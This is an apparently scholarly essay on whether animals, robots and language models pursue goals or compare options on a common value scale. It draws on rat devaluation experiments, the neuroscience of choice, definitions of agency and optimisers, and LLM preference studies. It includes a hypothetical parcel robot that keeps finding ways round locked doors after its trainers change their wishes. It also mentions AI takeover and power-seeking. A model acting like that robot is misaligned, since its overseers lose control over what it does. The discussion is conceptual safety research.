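A learner can also acquire tendencies to act without storing a value for each act. In an actor-critic learner, the critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, and the actor has a tendency towards each possible act. The tendency towards an act strengthens when the act turns out better than the critic estimated and weakens when it turns out worse.

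Suppose four acts bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Hayden and Niv explain that the actor's tendencies might end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner would always take the third act, which is one of the two best. But the actor would contain no record that the second act is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. The researchers then asked them to choose between the less rewarding option of the first pair and the less punishing option of the second. People tended to pick the less punishing one, although an option that sometimes brings a reward is clearly worth more than one that sometimes brings a punishment. They seem to have learned which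 option to favour within each pair, without putting all four on one scale.

Sripada replies that learners of this kind still need a common scale during training. An actor-critic learner that needs both food and safety has to express them in the same units of reward before it can adjust its tendencies. That is correct, but the learner doesn't compare its options on that scale when it chooses. The difference matters in Palminteri's experiment, where anyone who had compared the options on a common scale would have chosen differently.

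Sripada also argues that an optimal set of tendencies conveys information about value, because it picks out the acts with the highest expected value. This argument is much weaker, because by the same reasoning any habit that happened to be the best available would contain a representation of value. Describing a system as if it represented value would then be enough to show that it has a working part that does so.

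A better reply is that people may compare methods of choosing on a common scale, even when they have no such scale for the options themselves, such as flats. Sripada cites experiments in which people relied more on planning when good performance paid more, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. This suggests that they weighed the expected benefit of planning against the time and effort it took. Similar work suggests that people learn when each heuristic is worth using. Sripada concedes that someone following a heuristic doesn't choose among the options directly by their value, and that the evidence for this account is not decisive.

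A common scale would not make people consistent either. Suppose half of a company's managers prefer candidate A, who has a better personality, and half prefer B, who works harder. When a third candidate much like A applies, A's share falls to about a quarter while B's hardly changes. Sripada explains this with a model in which attention moves between personality and work ethic, and each comparison adds to the candidates' running totals. The two similar candidates gain at the same moments, so they split the wins that A would otherwise have had alone. The totals are on a common scale, but the managers' choices still depend on who else has applied, which no fixed utility function over the candidates would allow.

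### What newer experiments add

In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) studied how people value combinations of goods. Fourteen people bid up to $20 for snacks, other small items and pairs of these. Each person then had brain scans over three days while making more than 900 choices between one of these items or pairs and a sum of money.

People tended to bid less for a pair of items than the sum of their bids for each one. On the researchers' simplest model, someone who bid $4 for each of two items would bid about $6.67 for the pair, not $8. The scans suggested that the same brain regions handled single items and pairs. In several parts of the prefrontal cortex, a program trained to predict bids from activity during single-item trials could also predict bids for pairs, and one trained on pairs could predict bids for single items.

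But one prefrontal region seemed to use different scales for single items and pairs. Its activity matched a bid's size relative to other bids of the same kind better than it matched the dollar amount. The average bid was $3.34 for a single food and $5.96 for a pair, so $5 was a high bid for one food and a low bid for two. A region that rescales in this way could fail Hayden and Niv's additivity test even if it represents value. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between a single item and a pair, so we don't know how people would have made that comparison, which a common scale is supposed to make possible.

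Schultz's group tested how single neurons respond to combinations of juices. Some orbitofrontal neurons responded similarly to two mixtures the animal liked equally, although the mixtures contained different amounts of each juice. They responded more strongly to a mixture the animal preferred, even if it contained less of one juice. These responses are hard to explain if the neurons only identify what is on offer, though this doesn't rule out effects of attention.

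Stimulating the brain provides stronger evidence because it can show whether brain activity affects choice. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Weaker currents biased the monkeys' choices by raising the value of particular offers, and stronger currents disrupted their ability to value and compare offers.

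Other experiments complicate this result. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, damaging or inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex has had conflicting effects on choice. Researchers have also found value signals in several other regions, and interfering with those regions affects decisions too. The negative result in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* concerns the part nearest the midline, whereas in monkeys, damage to the central part impaired choices. Miller, Botvinick and Brody raise a more serious difficulty in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. If their conclusion holds beyond rodents, some of the recorded value signals may belong to Sripada's learning phase.

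In *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* (2026), activity near the midline of people's prefrontal cortex followed the value of whatever decision they were about to make, whether to accept an offer or to explore further. We would expect this from a general scale, but also from a signal that appears only after the comparison is over. There is good evidence that value signals influence some choices between goods, but much weaker evidence that one stable scale covers everything a person might do.

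### A central switch

Even if a brain compared everything on one scale, it would still need a way to turn the comparison into a single movement. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney proposed in 1999 that this is the main function of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that receive signals from most of the areas that can start a movement.

In their account, the basal ganglia block every act by default. Their output cells fire constantly, which inhibits the circuits that produce movement. Each system that could control the body sends a signal whose strength reflects the urgency of its act. The signal excites cells in the striatum, where most inputs enter the basal ganglia, and these cells inhibit the output cells that are blocking that act. At the same time, another structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output cells for all acts, which strengthens every block.

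A simplified example shows why both effects are needed. Suppose the block on each act starts at 5, and an act goes ahead once its block falls below 2. A rat's feeding system sends a request of 6, and its escape system sends one of 9. Together, the requests strengthen both blocks by 5, to 10. Each request then reduces its own block by its own strength, leaving 4 for eating and 1 for escaping, so the rat runs. Without the general strengthening, both blocks would have fallen to 0, and the rat would have tried to eat and run at once.

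This is the best biological candidate for a single arbiter. It needs a common scale for comparing the strength of requests, but that scale needn't measure what the acts are worth. A sudden noise might produce a strong request to escape without anything in the rat estimating the benefits of escaping. Like the bidding robot, the switch doesn't need a fixed goal. There may also be several arbiters, because the basal ganglia contain parallel loops that deal with different kinds of movement and thought.

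### Competition across many areas

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek gives a less centralised account. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain starts planning several possible movements at once, instead of choosing the cup first and then planning the movement. These partial plans compete across many areas of the cortex that help to guide movement, and the basal ganglia are one of several influences on the competition.

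Recordings from areas that control eye movements fit this account. Spurrett describes experiments by Platt and Glimcher in which monkeys looked at one of two targets to earn juice. Before the eyes moved, activity in the part of the brain's map corresponding to each target varied with the reward the monkey could expect from looking there. These neurons represented the value of a movement, whereas those in the orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of the juice regardless of the movement. Later work found that eye-movement neurons of this kind also reflected the value of social rewards. So brains may represent value in several places, including the circuits that carry out the choice.

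Competition can produce a single decision without a switch. Hayden and Niv give the example of a bee swarm looking for a home. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Scouts that find a good site advertise it to other bees, and support builds until one site wins. No bee has to compare all the sites. If brains work similarly, they have an arbiter only in the sense that the process ends in one act.

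Behaviour alone can't show which account is right. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 25 people walk through a virtual room while following a path, avoiding obstacles or collecting targets. A model that gave each task its own values and added them up predicted people's routes well. But people might have taken the same routes whether their brains added up the values in one place or many areas influenced one another. The two accounts also overlap, because Cisek's gives the basal ganglia a role and the 1999 account doesn't require the basal ganglia to work out the details of each movement.

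### What evolution would favour

Even if a common scale is useful, Spurrett argues that evolution would produce a complete one only under certain conditions. Evolution should favour preferences, which Spurrett defines as internal representations of worth, when an animal can use the same parts of its body for different purposes, when simple cues don't reliably indicate the best action, and when the benefits justify the extra brain tissue and processing. An airbag, for example, doesn't need preferences because it has only one use and one trigger.

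In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett illustrates the first condition with an imaginary creature that, like a Swiss Army knife, has separate appendages for drinking, eating and scratching. It would have fewer conflicts to settle, but it would soon run out of room for appendages.

Spurrett also explains why a scale would have to be abstract. Calories might work as the scale for choosing between two patches of berries, but sometimes an animal needs water or time more than food. A strict order of priorities would need no scale, but it would rule out trade-offs, as it did for the robot that put avoiding injuries first.

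This reasoning doesn't imply a fixed goal. An animal could rank acts without a model of the world, as the parcel robot did with its table of scores, so Spurrett suggests that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. If so, an animal could have had a scale for ranking acts before it could represent the outcomes it would pursue as goals.

We also shouldn't expect the scale to be complete. Neurons have a limited range, so they represent amounts relative to a changing baseline. Comparing everything takes too long, so an animal may first choose between broad activities, such as foraging and resting, and only then between berries. Some acts are too urgent for any comparison. Processes such as attention would also work faster with rough local copies of the values than by consulting a central register, but the copies might disagree. Spurrett suggests that this could be why reminders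 of a drug still draw the attention of people who have given it up. Very hungry animals do take greater risks to feed, but either a single scale or a set of partial comparisons could produce that behaviour.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and holds that nothing in an organism combines its values into a single utility. Evolution has instead provided many "vicarious selectors", which reject bad options before natural selection eliminates the organisms that choose them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Other selectors include pain, hormones, learned associations and social norms. Each covers different aspects of a situation and different spans of time.

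The strong version of this claim goes beyond the evidence. It rests on a general argument about evolution and complexity, and it doesn't explain why stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex would raise the value of particular offers. A weaker version, that brains use a common scale for some choices but not for many others, fits well with Spurrett's patchwork.

The proposal also retains something like an arbiter. When a person's values conflict, the selectors are supposed to resolve the conflict in a global workspace, a system that makes information available across the brain during conscious thought. They needn't share a goal to do this, even though natural selection shaped them all.

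## What separates a learned score from a goal

An animal may spit out a berry because it tastes bitter, without knowing that the berry would have harmed it. Another may leave the berry alone because it remembers that such berries made it ill. Both avoid the poison, but only the second is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses an act because of an outcome it represents and how much it now wants that outcome. An agent can instead rely on a cached score, a stored estimate of an act's worth that it uses without working out what the act will lead to. Psychologists who study animal learning have developed ways to tell whether an animal is acting on a goal or a cached score.

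### Making the food unwanted

In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by letting it eat some and then injecting it with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again, but no food arrives.

If the rat presses only because past rewards gave pressing a high cached score, it should press as much as before, since the nausea followed the food rather than the pressing and nothing has lowered that score. If the rat presses because it represents the food and wants it, it should press less. The experimenters have to withhold the food during this test, because if pressing still produced the sickening food, even a rat with only cached scores would soon learn to press less.

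The classic demonstration is *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), the rats earned 50 rewards with one press each, then another 50 at an average of nine presses each, or about 500 presses in all. They also received a different food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then used illness to put some rats off the earned food and others off the free food. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) reports that the rats put off the earned food pressed significantly less in the test than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

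The rats that disliked the earned food didn't completely stop pressing. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Dickinson's later explanation that the remaining presses were probably habitual. It concludes that, on this account, a goal-directed process and a habitual one can both contribute to the same act.

### The effect of long training

In 1982 Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, one press per reward, until they had earned either 100 or 500 rewards. Adams then made some rats in each group ill to put them off the food. While pressing produced no food, the illness treatment reduced pressing in the rats with 100 rewards but not in those with 500. When pressing produced food again, the rats that had been made ill pressed less in both groups. The rats with 500 rewards had therefore learned to dislike the food, but the dislike didn't affect their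 pressing until the food returned.

An act seems to become habitual partly through long exposure to the food it earns, as well as through repetition. Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards and gave them enough free food to match the total received by rats that had earned 500. Both groups kept pressing the lever after the food became unwanted.

In other experiments, practice didn't always produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several acts with different rewards, and even after long training, what the rats did still depended on which rewards they wanted. Klossek and colleagues tested 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to play clips from two cartoons. Half could choose between the butterflies each time, while the others saw only one butterfly at a time. After about ten clips from each cartoon, the researchers made one cartoon boring by playing its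 three clips five times. When neither butterfly worked anymore, the children who had been able to choose favoured the butterfly for the fresher cartoon, but the others didn't, although they had seen about as many clips.

In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just drunk some. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats quickly became insensitive to a reward's loss of value when the appearance of a lever signalled each new trial. Those rats were still sensitive after one session, and the researchers tested them again after six. The amount of training alone therefore can't tell us whether an agent is using a goal or a cached score, which may depend on how it learned the act.

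### Changing what the act does

*The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* sets two requirements for calling an act goal-directed. The agent must know what its act brings about, and it must use a representation of the outcome it desires. Devaluation changes how much the agent wants the outcome. To test whether the agent knows what its act brings about, experimenters change the contingency, the relation between the act and the outcome.

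Experimenters can do this by giving the animal the same reward whether or not it acts. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals then become less likely to perform the act. A stricter version makes the act counterproductive. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which rats pressed two levers for pellets. Both levers kept producing pellets, but the experimenters then began delivering sugar solution at random moments, about every 30 seconds, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever began to avoid the one that delayed the sugar, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both.

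We can test the parcel robot in a similar way by breaking its dock. The robot still needs to charge, but going to the dock no longer charges it. Suppose it is upstairs with a low battery and can either take the lift down to the dock or use a slow charger along the corridor. After three successful trips, its learned scores were 0.9 for taking the lift and 1.75 for docking. Let the score for the slow charger be 0.8.

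The building's computer now sends a message that the dock is broken. A robot that has only learned scores and has never received such a message cannot use it. It takes the lift because 0.9 is more than 0.8, tries to dock and earns nothing. The same learning rule then changes its scores as follows.

| Failed trips to the dock | Score for the lift | Score for docking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
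| 1 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

The lift's score goes up after the first failure. The robot updates that score when it starts to dock, and docking still has a high score then because the robot hasn't yet discovered that docking doesn't work. The robot has to make three useless trips before it prefers the slow charger.

A planning robot might store the facts that the lift leads to the ground floor, that the dock is there and that docking charges the battery. When the message arrives, it deletes the last of these facts, works out that taking the lift will no longer lead to a charged battery, and goes along the corridor without first having to make a failed trip to the dock.

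This comparison works only because the message is new to both robots. If the dock broke every week, the score learner could keep separate scores for days with and without a message, and would then respond as quickly as the planner. *What can associative learning do for planning?* shows how hard it can be to rule out learned scores as an explanation of animal behavior. Its simulated learner had no planner, but it reproduced the main patterns that people had taken as evidence of flexible planning in studies of apes and ravens. An impressive choice is good evidence of a goal only if nothing in the agent's past could have given that choice a high score.

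### Choosing between plans and cached scores

A brain that can both plan and use cached scores needs a way to choose between them. In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain follows whichever is more certain at the time. In their model, a controller in the prefrontal cortex searches through a tree of possible acts and their outcomes, and another in the dorsolateral striatum stores cached scores. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* explains that the cache records which act is expected to bring more reward but not what outcome it leads to. The cache therefore takes little computation to use but is slow to adapt.

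Each controller makes a different kind of error. Cached scores are unreliable early in training because they become accurate only gradually, and the score for an early step depends on the scores for later ones. A planner learns more from limited experience. For example, it needs only one ride to learn where the lift goes. But it rarely has time to follow every branch of the tree, and its shortcuts cause errors that practice doesn't remove.

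Suppose that after *n* rewards the cache's uncertainty is 22/*n* and the planner's is 2/*n* + 0.1, where the 0.1 comes from its shortcuts. After 100 rewards, the cache's uncertainty is 0.22 and the planner's is 0.12, so the planner is in control. After 500, they are 0.044 and 0.104, so the cache is in control. Control switches at 200 rewards. These illustrative numbers show how Adams's result could come from a sensible rule rather than a failure to think. The cached score is usually the better guide in a familiar setting, but the experimenters have arranged one of the rare cases where it isn't.

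This rule would be an arbiter that compares both controllers on a common scale of uncertainty. However, it chooses between ways of pursuing food, not between food and another goal, and it needs no goal of its own. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the same effect of long training with a different rule, which weighs the accuracy of planning against its speed. The effect therefore can't establish that brains compare uncertainties.

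Experiments on rats with brain damage give some support to the idea of two controllers. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to certain other areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, makes rats less sensitive. But *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that an animal can fail the devaluation test without having formed a habit, because it may have trouble recalling what it learned or using it.

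The two controllers may also be less separate than the model suggests. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Dolan and colleagues scanned people's brains during choices and found that a signal in the striatum reflected both cached scores and plans, in proportions that matched the people's behaviour. They had expected it to reflect cached scores alone. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) write that goal-directed and habitual choice are probably two ends of a spectrum.

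### What makes something an agent

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed broader criteria for having goals. A thermostat, a robot with a table of scores and a robot that plans make useful test cases.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates this with a rat that has learned to take three steps and press a lever. If the rat instead starts six steps away, it might take three steps and paw at the air, or it might walk to the lever. If we expect it to walk to the lever, we are treating it as having a goal.

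Saying that a thermostat wants a warm room rarely predicts anything that a description of its switch doesn't. If someone holds a candle under it, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, which the switch explains more simply than the idea that the thermostat was fooled. Assuming a goal is much more useful for predicting what the score learner will do, since it will head for the dock from any corridor it has learned about. But that assumption also leads us to expect, wrongly, that the robot will avoid a broken dock. The planner behaves as if it has the goal in both cases.

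*Two Tales of AI Takeover* divides this kind of goal-directedness into internal coherence and behavioural flexibility. A system is coherent if its components work towards the same result, and flexible if it can get round obstacles. A cactus is coherent but inflexible, because it grows spines even in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it. An agent whose goals keep changing may be very flexible without being coherent over time, so by this standard flexibility alone is not evidence of a fixed top-level goal.

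Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that Dennett's approach works only if we already know what goals a system is likely to have. We know roughly what rats want, but we don't know this about an unfamiliar neural network. Ngo therefore thought we should examine how a system reaches its decisions.

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a definition of this kind, under which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that do well by an objective it explicitly represents. A thermostat isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. The planner is one if it represents a charged battery as its objective and compares routes to it. The score learner is a borderline case because it searches its acts for the one with the highest number, but the numbers are attached to the acts and it has no separate objective for judging them.

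Ngo thought this definition was promising but had two problems. Nobody knows what counts as an explicit representation in a human brain, so the definition might exclude people. It might also include gradient descent, which searches for settings that score well but is nothing like a person making plans.

He proposed judging systems on six traits, each a matter of degree. An agent has self-awareness if it understands that it is part of the world and affects it. Planning means considering many possible sequences of behaviour, and consequentialism means choosing between them by their outcomes. Scale is how far the agent's concerns extend in space and time. Coherence means that the whole agent works toward the plan it judges best, and flexibility means that it adapts that plan when circumstances change.

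A thermostat would score close to zero on most of these traits. The score learner is fairly coherent, but it doesn't plan and adapts slowly. The planner scores much higher on planning, consequentialism and flexibility, but its goals concern only the building. Ngo thought people lack coherence when their goals conflict or change a lot. So an agent could be highly intelligent, and score well on the other five traits, without having one goal that unites everything it does.

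Ngo also argued that agency doesn't automatically come with intelligence. A system trained to answer questions might answer them better than people do and have none of the six traits. He acknowledged that training in open-ended environments would favour agents that plan over long periods, and that companies would find such agents useful. These are reasons to expect capable AIs to have goals, but they depend on training and the market, not on what intelligence is.

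In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples with correct answers, are not. Both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency on an earlier account by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin adds that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they make possible later.

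For example, a program that has learned to read addresses on parcels can read one label correctly without affecting which label it reads next. When the parcel robot takes the lift, however, it changes what it can do next, which is why the lift acquired its score. The score learner is therefore an agent in Butlin's sense. The thermostat isn't, because it has learned nothing. Its output affects the temperature it later measures, but only because somebody wired it that way.

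Butlin has also argued that a learner can act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. The planner does this, but the score learner doesn't. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes a similar ability a condition of agency itself, holding that agents are systems that can model what would happen if they acted differently. On this view, the score learner would not be an agent.

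These accounts differ mainly on the score learner, and much of the difference is over whether to call its behaviour agency. All of them are compatible with the claim that the learner's behaviour is sensitive to what its acts have led to in the past, and that it can't use news about what they will lead to now. The choice of word matters less than whether someone expects the robot to respond to the message about the dock.

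### Clean and messy goals

The planner in these examples is unusually tidy because its goal is a separate entry. If an engineer changed "battery charged" to "parcel in room 109", the same planning routine would work just as well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. He describes such a system as a goal slot plus a goal-pursuing engine, which includes the system's knowledge and its ability to work out how to achieve a goal. In messy goal-directedness, pursuit of a goal emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to separate what the system wants from what it knows or can do.

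Carlsmith relates this to how easily apparent goal pursuit breaks down. Some writers call a system "sphexish", after a type of wasp, if it follows routines that stop serving their apparent purpose when circumstances change slightly. Carlsmith thinks people are partly sphexish. We can reason about an unfamiliar task and often do it decently on the first attempt. But someone may reach into a cookie jar without having decided to, and a bond trader may rely on instincts that would fail in another market.

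In people, values and skills can also be mixed together. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion distracts him and slows him down. He can't direct all his abilities at any goal he likes, as an agent with a clean goal slot could.

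A wrapper-mind needs something close to a clean goal slot whose contents nothing inside the agent can change. In a messy agent, learning a new skill or losing a habit may slightly alter what the agent pursues, so there is no single slot to protect. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect some movement both toward and away from a clean goal slot. An agent with many different tasks benefits from reasoning it can apply to any goal, but limited time and memory favour heuristics for common situations. He thinks even somewhat superhuman AIs may stay partly sphexish, and that this wouldn't make them safe, since people are messy too and still seek power.

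### A measure and its critics

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, we might be able to measure it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The formula measures how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying to maximise a given utility function, such as one that gives 1 for reaching some cheese and 0 otherwise.

Real agents make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for them. For each achievable average utility, the method takes the most random way of choosing that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single decision, this gives each act a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the act's expected utility. When β is 0, the choice is completely random, and as β rises, the best act becomes more likely. The last step is to find the β that best fits the system's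 behaviour.

For one choice among *n* acts, the measure is

average of log₂ *q*(act) − log₂(1/*n*)

where *q*(act) is the probability that the best-fitting model gave to the act the system took. This is how much better the model predicts than a blind guess. Suppose a mouse at a fork turns towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that turn a probability of 0.9, so the measure is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1, and one that turned at random would score 0.

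The measure depends on the conditions in which we observe the system. While the dock works, the score learner and the planner may make the same choices and get the same scores. After the dock breaks, the score learner's useless trips lower its score for the goal of charging. The formula can therefore quantify the result of a devaluation or contingency test, but we still have to run the test.

MacDermott and colleagues also extend the measure to systems whose utility function we don't know. They have to limit the functions they consider, because otherwise even Shah's robot that lies on the floor and twitches would get a perfect score.

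Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They imagine putting the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good because none brings it closer to cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. If the maze instead contains a black hole that will swallow the mouse wherever it goes, it is unclear whether the mouse's choices affect the result, because that depends on how we set up the model.

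These cases are less damaging than they look. A score of 0 in a maze without cheese correctly indicates that this maze can't reveal whether the mouse wants cheese, and we can find out by using another maze. A system may also fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that researchers have since proposed addressing this by first measuring the system's abilities and then measuring how fully it uses them.

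Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Each description is a different goal, and all of them may get the same score in a single maze. Further tests can separate some of them. For example, if we feed the mouse bread until it is full and it still runs to the cheese, it wasn't only trying to stop being hungry. But there are always finer distinctions, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

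Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can see each other move. The best move for each mouse depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals in groups of people or AIs, though a quantity can be real even if it is too hard to compute.

Looking inside the system doesn't avoid these problems. Other researchers trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using examples of networks trained in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this still depends on someone's choice of examples, and that it can't easily distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one. They conclude that any measure of goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but some models are still better than others. Before the dock breaks,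 we can write down what each model predicts the robot will do, and only one prediction will be correct.

### Whether a planner's goals are its own

Many planners get their preferences from learned scores. AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a learned estimate of who will win to judge the positions it reaches. Suppose the parcel robot does the same. It uses its map to work out where each route leads, then chooses the route whose outcome has the highest learned score. Having a charged battery scores 2, and having delivered a parcel scores 1.

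One reason to deny that the robot has goals of its own is that these outcomes matter to it only because training attached numbers to them. If the trainers had attached a 2 to blocking the fire exit, the robot would have planned just as carefully to block it. The trainers want the parcels delivered, so perhaps the goal is theirs.

A goal can belong to an agent that didn't choose it, just as people's original likes and dislikes belong to them. Suppose the trainers decide that nobody should receive parcels after five o'clock but forget to retrain the robot. At six it is still finding ways round locked doors to deliver them. To predict this, we need to know which outcomes the robot represents and how it scores them. If we relied on the trainers' wishes, we would wrongly expect it to stop at five. In that sense the goal is the robot's own. The example also shows how to apply Turner's distinction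 between being trained on reward and wanting it, since a planner wants reward only if reward is among the outcomes it plans for.

Some philosophers think that human desires are much like learned scores. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* proposes that to desire something is, roughly, to expect it to be rewarding. If that is right, we can't dismiss the robot's goals merely because they depend on expected reward. However, the theory is about animals' reward systems and may not extend to every machine that stores a number.

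A better reason for doubt is that the robot's plans always end in a stored score. Suppose it learns that it will go out of service tonight after one last delivery, for which it has enough power. If it looks only one outcome ahead, it will compare its score of 2 for charging with its score of 1 for delivering, and go to charge. It is goal-directed about reaching the charger, since it might find a way around a broken lift, but it pursues charging itself much as a habit-bound rat presses the lever. A robot that looked further ahead would see that the charge was useless. Yet it would still rely on a stored score for deliveries, and that score might be out of date because the person in room 109 no longer wants the parcel.

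Rats seem to have the same limitation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which rats became ill once after earning sugar solution. When later tested without sugar, they pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar again since the illness. They apparently had to discover that they now disliked it before that dislike could affect their plans. Rescorla, however, found in another laboratory that rats pressed less even without the extra taste. When Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two acts in sequence, the illness alone reduced the second act, but the first fell only after another taste. So an animal can represent an outcome and still act on an old estimate of how much it wants that outcome.

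This suggests that learned scores and goals can work together. To have a goal, an agent must represent an outcome. If it represents several possible outcomes, it also needs something that makes one more attractive than another, which a learned score can provide. The robot with a simple table of scores doesn't represent an outcome.

Some neuroscientists would still require more of a goal than a planner needs. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, define a goal as a link between an emotionally important outcome, signs of progress towards it, and a plan for reaching it. They think people weigh costs and benefits carefully when they select a goal, but once they commit to it, progress becomes rewarding in itself. This would explain why someone can spend hours on solitaire that they would never have judged worth the time. A robot that compares every outcome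 afresh at each step has no such commitment. Its designers could add some by making the current goal harder to displace, much as they would to stop the robot from dithering.

Goals also influence learned scores. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) compare a skier who is looking for friends with one who is trying to win a slalom race. On the same slope, the two skiers have different choices and count different events as success. Molinaro and Collins suggest people may choose goals by their expected value. Learned scores would then help select a goal, which would determine what is rewarding. They admit that this makes the theory somewhat circular, but think the circularity could help explain habits and addiction. It also allows the goal to change. For example, a skier who sees a friend fall can give up the race and go to help.

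## What experiments on language models' preferences show

Researchers have asked language models thousands of questions to find out whether the models compare unlike things on a common scale, and have then tested whether the resulting ranking affects what the models do. Large models rank outcomes quite consistently, but they often work no harder for an outcome at the top of the ranking than for one at the bottom.

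### Turning answers into a ranking

Most of these experiments start with forced choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

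The researchers then fitted numbers to the answers. They assumed that an outcome's worth to the model varies from one occasion to the next, with average μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.

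Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is 1, and a model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time. The averages that fit these choices are 2 for the horse, 1 for the kayak and 0 for the parrot. They predict that the model will pick the horse over the parrot 98% of the time, even if nobody has tested that pair. If it usually picks the parrot instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of averages can fit them.

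Researchers can therefore count cycles, or hold back some of the answers and check how many the fitted numbers predict. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models. In the largest, the probability of a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) was below 1%. Values fitted to a model's choices predicted those choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results.

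Large models therefore choose between described outcomes as if they had a common scale. The researchers worked out exchange rates between outcomes, much as neuroscientists did for grape and apple juice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave answers that implied one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, although it may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

Some evidence also suggests that the models use the scale, rather than only choosing as if they did. The researchers trained simple programs to predict an outcome's fitted number from a model's internal activity. For larger models, the predicted numbers accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted numbers did. But a network can contain information that plays no part in its choices, so this doesn't prove that the models use the scale.

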